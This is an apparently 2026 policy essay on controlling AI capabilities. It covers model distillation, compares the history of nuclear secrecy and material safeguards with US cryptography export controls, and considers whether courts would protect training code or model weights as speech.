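Anthropic says its defences have also cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers are paying customers, so a company that ignores them makes more money in the short term. One company's defences may also send distillers to other companies. In November, Moonshot reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

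That makes cooperation between companies valuable, and both Anthropic and the agencies call for more of it. Toner says companies already share some information about distillation, but their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing in case it breaks competition law. Toner asked the Justice Department to make clear that joint defence is legal, and also warned in the testimony that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they made American products worse or took staff away from detecting cyberattacks.

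Governments have mostly limited themselves to warnings. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne. After the agencies published their advisory in September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. By mid-October the US executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over it, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

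The November rule on remote access to chips may affect distillation more than any of these warnings. AsiaOne suggests that distillation could weaken chip controls by letting Chinese developers build on American models' abilities. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. Both can be true, since a developer with good distilled data needs less compute to reach a given skill but still needs some. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

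## Did nuclear controls work by keeping secrets or by guarding material?

Governments have tried before to control both a dangerous product and the knowledge behind it, most seriously with nuclear weapons. Guarding the material probably achieved more than keeping secrets. In the 1960s three young physicists designed a plausible bomb from public sources, but nobody could build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be counted. Secrecy still slowed newcomers, because documents left out much of the skill needed. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium eventually spread anyway, but bad management has since held back many countries that wanted a bomb. AI chips share some of the features that make nuclear material controllable, while model weights share almost none.

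### What the law kept secret and what inspectors count

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. It stays legally secret even after publication, until the government declassifies it, although publication ends most export controls.

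From 1946 to 1954 the United States refused to share any nuclear technology with other countries, a strategy that Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, calls "develop and deny". After that it sold civilian reactors to countries that accepted conditions such as inspections. Energy Department rules known as Part 810 control the technical help that goes with this trade. An American engineer who wants to advise a foreign nuclear project needs authorisation. The rules grant it in advance for much of the work in friendly countries, and the department decides the other cases individually. The rules exempt publicly available information, but they cover training and advice as well as documents, so they come closer to licensing know-how than anything US law applies to language models.

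The other kind of control, called safeguards, applies to the material itself. The quantity of uranium or plutonium does not change outside a reactor, so whatever enters a plant must still be there or have left in the product or the waste. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether the figures add up. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb, though critics think the figure is too high.

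Accounting for nuclear material is never exact. If a plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, eight missing kilograms would be only one per cent of the total, and ordinary measurement error might hide the loss. Inspectors also can't verify everything, so they check samples. According to Acton, safeguards can't physically stop a government from using its own material for weapons, but they make it likely that other countries will find out early.

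The weakness of born-classified secrecy became obvious in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's conjectures about how hydrogen bombs work. The Energy Department got a judge to block the article temporarily. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how the case backfired by drawing attention to the article, in effect officially confirming some of Morland's guesses, and turning the collection of such information into a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a report on hydrogen bombs that officials had declassified by mistake. It was on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

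The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether it may stop someone from publishing a secret they worked out independently. A government trying to suppress an AI training method would face the same practical difficulty, because suing a researcher who had rediscovered it would show every other laboratory that the method was worth copying.

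### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how far a country could get toward building a nuclear bomb without secret information. "Nth country" was analysts' name for whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which gets government records declassified, has published the redacted files.

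Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and added a third, Robert Selden, in 1965. They had to design a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers and that would significantly affect its foreign relations. They could use unclassified publications, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't give away an answer.

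When the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing. Weapons designers whose names they never learned then calculated what would have happened and sent back the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

The project was supposed to last a year but took three, with the physicists working part-time. By the end of 1966 they had a complete design for a plutonium bomb. It was too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it. After they briefed officials around the country, a Livermore designer told them that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

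Nautilus concludes that difficulty getting plutonium or uranium held countries back, rather than a lack of know-how. The files support the point about material, since producing the plutonium was the main expense. The report estimated that the plants would cost $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff.

The experiment only partly supports the point about know-how. Nobody built anything, and the three physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a test site, with people able to run them. Livermore's designers gave them reliable results for experiments that a real programme would have had to set up itself, and would probably have got wrong. The physicists also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank,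 the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested that they could not. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

Selden and Dobson showed that secrecy could not protect the basic design. Building a working device from that design was a separate problem, and Frank doubted that documents alone would be enough. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

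### Why copying took as long as inventing

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) developed Frank's doubt into the argument that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so each new programme has to reinvent part of the work even when it has the plans. They argued that if everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill would be lost as the people who had it died, and the bomb would to some extent be "uninvented".

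Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos during the Second World War. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because engineering that had looked simple proved difficult.

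MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer simulations, however detailed, did not replace human judgement. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, according to Dennis, the United States had only about 50 such designers.

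Their last body of evidence is the record of the countries that followed. MacKenzie's book gives these dates, some of them approximate:

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None from an earlier programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
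| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No sign of an attempt to copy |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no full design |

The Soviet and British programmes are the most useful cases because both set out to copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a diagram and a thorough description of the bomb. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, since his team still had to repeat the Americans' calculations and tests.

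Besides documents, Britain had the experience of more than 20 members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos. Several of them wrote a manual from memory. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but none of them had seen every stage of the work, and knowing what a part should be like was not enough to make it. Planners in 1944 had expected a staff of fewer than 400 for all of Britain's atomic research. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and the bomb they built differed from the one they had meant to copy.

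These dates are weaker evidence than they appear because they include the years each country spent producing its plutonium or uranium. The Soviet Union had to build an industry for that in a country wrecked by war. Britain's programme also had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff. A country could therefore have been slow because it lacked skill, material or money, and the total time doesn't separate these causes.

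When the American weapons laboratory at Livermore opened in 1952, it had access to nuclear material and its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had chosen to try something new instead of copying a design that worked, so the failures are better evidence of the value of experience than of the difficulty of copying.

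Every other country MacKenzie and Spinardi studied seems to have succeeded with its first test. They admit that this counts against a strong version of their theory, because it is surprising if skill is so hard to acquire. However, a later first test, North Korea's in 2006, mostly failed.

Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that earlier programmes show newcomers roughly how hard the task is, and that engineers can learn relevant skills from nuclear power or conventional weapons. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

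Dennis accepts a weaker form of the theory. In his view, a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but the shortage seldom stops it. He also notes that tacit knowledge can be built into equipment. When biologists first learned to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory relied on one technician who could do it reliably, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

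The idea of uninvention has survived in the study of disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse. For controls on new programmes, Dennis's version seems closer to the record. Newcomers' lack of skill gave other governments some years to act, and the number of years depended on what else the newcomers lacked.

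### How the centrifuge spread

A country that has to make its own bomb material needs to know how, and that knowledge spread far. The best-documented example is the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium for reactors or for bombs. In this case, guarding secrets is hard to separate from guarding material, because anyone who can build centrifuges can eventually produce the material.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes much of how the engineer Gernot Zippe carried centrifuge know-how from the Soviet Union to Germany and the United States. Zippe was in a Soviet detention camp after the Second World War when a German scientist recruited him for a Soviet laboratory, where he led experimental work on centrifuges. In 1956 he left the Soviet Union and joined the German company Degussa, and at a conference the next year he realised how advanced his Soviet team's designs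 were. He worked in the United States from 1958 to 1960 and shared results with American and German officials. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), specifications in a report he wrote in 1960 helped Iraqi scientists with their own centrifuges decades later.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch contractor, moved centrifuge technology again. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had pooled their centrifuge work, and their industrial partners founded Urenco in 1971. Khan gained access to classified designs in 1974. A veteran of the programme said that the Dutch partner had given him so much because it was in a hurry to get a German machine running. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

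Tighter security at one Dutch contractor might not have kept centrifuges out of all these countries. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that most countries no longer needed someone like Khan to obtain centrifuges. He studied how centrifuges were developed in 20 countries and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret supported this conclusion. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources.

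In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The machine needed for a weapons programme had hardly changed, while ordinary engineering had improved beyond what the machine required. Kemp doesn't claim that secrecy was always useless, since the tools were state of the art when the United States designed its policy in the 1950s, but a secret loses its value once any competent team can work it out.

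Kemp makes one exception, for states that can't run a research programme. He names Libya and, less confidently, Iraq. For other states, he thinks governments should worry less about access to technology and more about a country's reasons for wanting a bomb, such as fear of its neighbours or a desire for status.

Kemp's evidence concerns the ability to enrich uranium, which is several steps short of a weapon. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges and stopped there. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. If Kemp is right about how many countries could have built centrifuges, much of the difference must come from countries that chose not to try, and neither secrecy nor inspections can fully explain that choice.

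### Why many who tried still failed

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) found that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if centrifuges had become so easy to build. All seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Six had failed, and Iran's programme was unresolved.

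Hymans mainly blames management. He argues that scientists do this kind of work well when their bosses let them make professional decisions, and that many of the later programmes belonged to rulers who relied on fear. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took over the programme in the 1980s, and in 1987 he asked the leader of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The leader thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and he was given 45 days. In the rush that followed, an expensive part cracked on its first test. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

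Libya bought everything Khan offered. After the country gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in crates. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* argues that both dictators had weakened their own state institutions to keep power, which left them little ability to run a complicated technical project.

Hymans gives export controls and inspections some of the credit, because they closed the easiest routes. But in his account they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about 20 years after programmes had begun to slow down. Kemp's research helps to expose a weakness in Hymans's comparison. Many well-run countries that could have built a bomb after 1970 never started, so the later group contains a larger share of badly run ones, which partly explains its low success rate.

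The political scientist Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, thinks controls did more than this, and argues that Khan's theft may even have slowed his customers. Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped plans for a simpler machine of its own in favour of the stolen design. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took an average of two.

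Khan's customers also needed the same unusual parts and had to buy them abroad, which gave intelligence agencies purchases they could track. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment of parts from the factory to the ship and stopped it. Knowledge of the shared design later helped someone sabotage Iran's machines. In Montgomery's account, controls on equipment helped even when they failed to stop a sale, because buyers who evaded them had to use suppliers that other governments could watch.

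Comparing six years with two doesn't settle whether the theft hurt Pakistan, because the countries and the machines were both different. Pakistan might have taken longer than average with any design. It eventually enriched enough uranium for several weapons and tested them in 1998. Still, the case suggests that a stolen design can be worth less to the thief than to its owner, because a thief can lose years on a design too advanced for local industry.

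The missing skill could be quite small. Iran had plenty of information about centrifuges, but many of its early machines broke for no obvious reason. According to Carrigan, the engineers eventually traced the fault to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. They lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work to the mistake. An experienced colleague might have prevented it with one sentence, but the team was able to find the cause on its own by working patiently.

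Carrigan found that successful programmes nearly always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories. South Africa sent several future laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States under a scheme to spread peaceful nuclear technology. Some of the tacit knowledge that secrecy was supposed to protect therefore spread with official approval.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

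Nuclear safeguards work because of physical facts about uranium and plutonium. Chips share some of these features, and weights share almost none:

| Question | Bomb material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does a theft leave less behind? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | Only through wear | No |
| Does each extra user need more? | Yes | Yes | No, apart from the chips to run it |
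| Does the amount needed fall quickly? | No | Yes | One copy is always enough |

The first two rows show why inspectors cannot account for weights the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. If someone steals eight kilograms of plutonium, the plant has eight kilograms less, but if someone copies a model's weights, the developer still has the complete file and an inspector who counted files would find nothing missing. A government that seizes stolen plutonium can also be sure that the thief no longer has it, whereas it can never be sure that it has seized the last copy of a file. Security for weights therefore has to prevent the first theft, while nuclear controls can still recover material after one.

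Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that someone has to manufacture and ship, and because serving more users takes more chips. However, chips are reusable, which makes them more like centrifuges than plutonium. The same chip can train one model, then another, and then run both, whereas a piece of plutonium goes into only one bomb.

Kemp's history of the centrifuge is an uncomfortable precedent for chip controls. But the basic centrifuge design stayed the same while workshops around the world became capable of building it. Leading AI chips keep improving, so a country that learns to make today's chips may still be behind by the time it can. This should make chips harder to replace than centrifuges were, at least for a country that wants to keep up with the leaders.

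Someone who wants only a fixed capability is in a better position, because the compute needed to match an existing model shrinks severalfold each year, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb. An inspector can keep using eight kilograms of plutonium as a warning level for decades. A warning level for chips, like the AI Diffusion Rule's compute threshold, would go out of date unless officials kept lowering it, and each reduction would cover more companies with harmless purposes.

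Tacit knowledge probably protects AI less than it protected the bomb. A weapons programme could run few full tests, while an AI team can train small models, see them fail and try again within days. Kyutai could go through many failed runs while developing its speech model. AI researchers also publish more and change employers more freely than weapons designers did. The nuclear comparison works better for the largest training runs, where a mistake can waste weeks on thousands of chips and few people have any practice.

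A written description may not be enough to rebuild even a small model. Connor Leahy's failed attempt to rebuild GPT-2 from OpenAI's paper somewhat resembles the British experience with a manual written from memory. But the Brown students succeeded within months, so missing knowledge delayed the spread of GPT-2 far less than it delayed any country's bomb.

Urenco supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France under what Acton calls a "black box" arrangement, which lets the operators enrich uranium without learning the classified details of the machines. Customers of a hosted AI model can similarly use it without receiving its weights. The parallel fails with distillation, because a model's answers can help to train another model, while uranium enriched in a Urenco centrifuge can't be used to improve the customer's own centrifuges.

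Far more people also want capable AI than wanted nuclear weapons. Most countries that could have built a bomb decided they were better off without one, and treaties and alliances gave them reasons to stick to that decision, so nuclear controls had to hold back only a small number of determined governments. Nearly every government and large company wants capable AI, mostly for ordinary purposes such as writing software or treating patients, so similar controls would face many more people with a reason to get round them. Those ordinary purposes also make Kemp's advice to work on motives harder to follow.

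The most important difference is what a thief receives. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but the country still needed an industry and four years of work to build one. Khan sold Libya machines it could not assemble. Both countries had obtained something that only a capable organisation could turn into a weapon. Montgomery expects digital technologies to run into the same barriers when they spread, which seems right for a stolen training recipe. Stolen weights avoid most of these barriers because the developer's engineers have already done the difficult work.

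Securing model weights may therefore matter most against groups that, like Libya's nuclear programme, have money and bad intentions but little ability to manage research. The nuclear record suggests that keeping methods secret would delay, but not stop, a well-run state with enough chips.

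## What did export controls on cryptography achieve?

US export controls did not stop knowledge of cryptography from spreading. But they helped keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products until about 2000, even inside the United States, and the weak versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2015. Court cases from the period suggest that the US Constitution would protect published training code better than weights. This history, which critics of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models often cite, is a poor guide to retraining because, unlike retraining a model, a few people could write strong encryption and run it on a home computer.

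### Controlling research

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It was mostly a military subject until the 1970s, when university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

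In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its conferences might break the law on arms exports. Stanford University's lawyers advised Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, to present two students' papers himself that October, because a professor could better withstand a prosecution. He did so, and nobody faced charges.

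The government tried patent law next. Officials can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. In 1978 they issued such orders to George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed an encryption device, and to a Seattle group with a voice scrambler. The inventors complained publicly, and officials withdrew both orders within months.

According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), the government wanted the kind of "born classified" control over cryptography that the Energy Department claimed over nuclear weapons design. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research, but in 1981 the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for its opinion.

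### Controlling products

The government had more success controlling products. The law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a company that sold through dealers often didn't know who the final customer was. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere.

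In 1992 the government agreed to approve products quickly if they used certain methods with keys of no more than 40 bits. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break one in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key, the length in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), would have taken the same computer 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long, which is more than 5,000 years.

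A month of protection was too little for a company's product plans or personnel records. Yet even 40-bit encryption could have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. The NSA therefore benefited whenever ordinary people sent unencrypted messages.

The controls also limited the encryption available to Americans, even though they could legally buy any strength. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the home market cost extra and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere or left encryption out.

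### A book, a disk and four pages of code

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could read easily, and the government did nothing to stop it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

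Philip Karn, an engineer, tested whether the controls treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed at the back. The department said he could export the book without permission, but a disk containing the same code was a munition. Karn sued and lost in 1996, when a federal judge held that courts could not review the department's classification and rejected his free-speech claim. An appeals court sent the case back after responsibility for encryption moved to the Commerce Department, and the case ended without a higher court ruling on his claims.

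As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the government controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build encryption out of a public hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to demonstrate this. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, his instructions in English or even his academic paper, though it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued.

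Bernstein won, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel upheld the result by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, rules that require permission before publication are especially hard to justify. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could avoid the deadline by referring the case to the President, and applicants who were refused could not go to court.

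The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, and they expressed no view on object code, the version a computer runs. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, because most people who obtain it want to use it rather than read it.

The ruling never became a binding precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first and the rehearing never took place.

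Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The US Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. According to the ACLU of Ohio's summary of his case, *Junger v. Daley*, he also feared having to keep foreign students out of his class.

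In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that national security can outweigh that protection, but only if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules, so it never decided whether the old ones had been legal. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, *Junger* still binds federal courts in Ohio and three other states.

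### Why the government gave way

The government had already started to retreat. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit DES encryption fairly freely if they promised to develop products that would let the authorities recover users' keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a DES key in under three days. Two months later the government made 56-bit encryption easier to export, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

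In January 2000 the Commerce Department largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. Most retail products needed only a single review, and publishers of open-source code only had to notify the government. Stricter rules remained for some products, especially those sold to foreign governments or designed to protect large communications networks. In July, after the European Union ended controls among its members and close partners, the United States dropped its licence requirement for the same countries.

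Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the United States loosened its export controls. Online commerce needed encryption, and programmers around the world could add it to open-source software without help from an American company. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security. Five House committees had approved a bill to loosen the controls, and Vice President Al Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The spread of know-how made the controls less useful, but the companies that lost sales because of the controls also had the political influence to get them changed.

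### What the controls achieved

The controls failed to keep capable products from appearing abroad. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in June 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods that the researchers considered strong, which no longer included DES. Some of the companies that made these products would have existed anyway, but American rules gave them an advantage with customers who cared about security.

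A count of products doesn't show how many people used them. Diffie, who invented public-key cryptography with Hellman, and Landau both opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. They still judge that the policy prevented widespread use of encryption for 40 of its 50 years. That probably gives the controls too much credit, since few private customers wanted encryption for much of that time. Diffie and Landau also blame technical difficulty and weak demand for encryption's slow adoption.

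The 1990s give better evidence of an effect because demand was growing. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and one limited to 40 bits to most foreigners. Foreign experts could find stronger encryption, but ordinary users mostly used what came with the browser. The controls therefore delayed protection mainly for people who weren't trying to evade them. Whether that counts as a success depends on whose messages the NSA needed to read, because the delay helped with mass interception, but a foreign government or a careful criminal could use PGP.

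The weak versions also outlasted the rules that had created them. Web servers kept the old export modes so that they could still communicate with old browsers, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit them, which they called FREAK and Logjam. The attacks worked roughly like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a strongly encrypted connection.
2. An attacker between them changes the request to ask for an export-grade connection.
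3. The server answers with a weak 512-bit public key, or with weak numbers for agreeing on a secret, and the browser accepts them.
4. The attacker breaks the weak encryption and can then read or alter the traffic.

In the 1990s, breaking a 512-bit key took a large research effort, but by 2015 it cost about $100 in rented computing. The researchers who found Logjam estimated that it affected 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites. The victims included Americans, even though the export rules had never limited the encryption they could legally use in the United States.

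### Would the courts protect training code or weights?

Training code is source code, and researchers use it to explain their methods to each other, so someone who wanted to publish it would have a good argument that the First Amendment protects it. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the Bernstein opinion, thought the government's case was especially weak when it tried to restrict scientific ideas rather than encryption products. If other courts agreed, know-how would be harder to restrict than the products made with it.

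An American can usually publish training code without a licence because export law exempts published technology. But the Commerce Department denied that exemption to electronic encryption software in 1996, and it could try the same for AI. A court would then have to decide whether the danger justified the restriction. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, the government would have a weak case if foreign developers had already published equivalent code, because the restriction would prevent little harm.

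Source code that is kept secret has weaker First Amendment protection than published code. Diffie and Landau note that the government had long treated proprietary source code as part of a product, like an aircraft's maintenance manual, rather than as a publication. A laboratory that privately sent its training code to a foreign partner would probably find it harder to rely on Bernstein's arguments than a professor who posted similar code online.

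Weights are a harder case because even an expert who looks at them sees only a list of numbers, whereas a programmer can follow a short training program line by line. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly instruct a machine. Experts can learn something by studying them, but Rozenshtein doesn't think that is enough to make them speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

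Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, although the government could still win such a case. A restriction on weights might also violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, but most people use hosted models and never need the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct.

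Paradis (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He treats a language model's weights as data that represent a huge collection of speech, which people select as an editor selects pieces for an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the marks on a compact disc either. He argues that the government should have to meet the most demanding constitutional test before it restricts such models, but that the algorithms that run them usually deserve less protection because they are instructions for doing something.

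The compact disc is an imperfect comparison because a disc plays back what somebody recorded, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody chose. Paradis accepts that weights differ from ordinary compression in this way but finds no reason in existing law to treat them differently. His argument seems strongest against a rule that targets a model's opinions, such as a ban on training with certain newspapers. Rozenshtein's argument fits a rule about what a model can do, such as break into computers. Export officials are more likely to write that kind of rule.

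Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights. Based on the Bernstein opinion, these might include clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a prompt appeal to a court. Such protections would make a licensing system easier to defend but would limit how long officials could delay a release to investigate it.

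### The comparison in 2026

Critics quickly compared the June order with the cryptography disputes. The security firm LMG Security gave its July article, *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), the subtitle "Ghosts of the Crypto Wars". In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) remembers ordering a copy of the free operating system OpenBSD from Sri Lanka about 25 years ago, along with a T-shirt with an encryption program's source code printed on the back. The program's author had written it in Germany, where American export rules did not apply. Weeraman argues that strong encryption was already available abroad, so the controls restricted only American sellers and their foreign customers.

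Part of the comparison holds up well. Junger worried about teaching foreign students, and the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California. In both disputes, the government restricted American suppliers while people abroad could get something similar from other suppliers. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that this made the June order hard to sustain. Anthropic's own tests support the point for the software flaws in dispute, but they don't show that foreign models matched Fable at everything.

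Weeraman's account leaves out that the controls also weakened products for Americans and kept strong encryption from most people abroad for years. A similar control on AI might likewise delay ordinary users and small companies more than a foreign intelligence agency.

Cryptography is least comparable to AI in the resources needed to rebuild it. One student wrote Snuffle in four pages, and PGP ran on a home computer. A programmer who understood the published mathematics needed little else, whereas someone who understands how to train a leading model still needs thousands of chips. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, points out that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. That is evidence against relying on controls over weights or training code, but not against controlling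 chips.

Published model weights, however, are much more like PGP, since no government can recall the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

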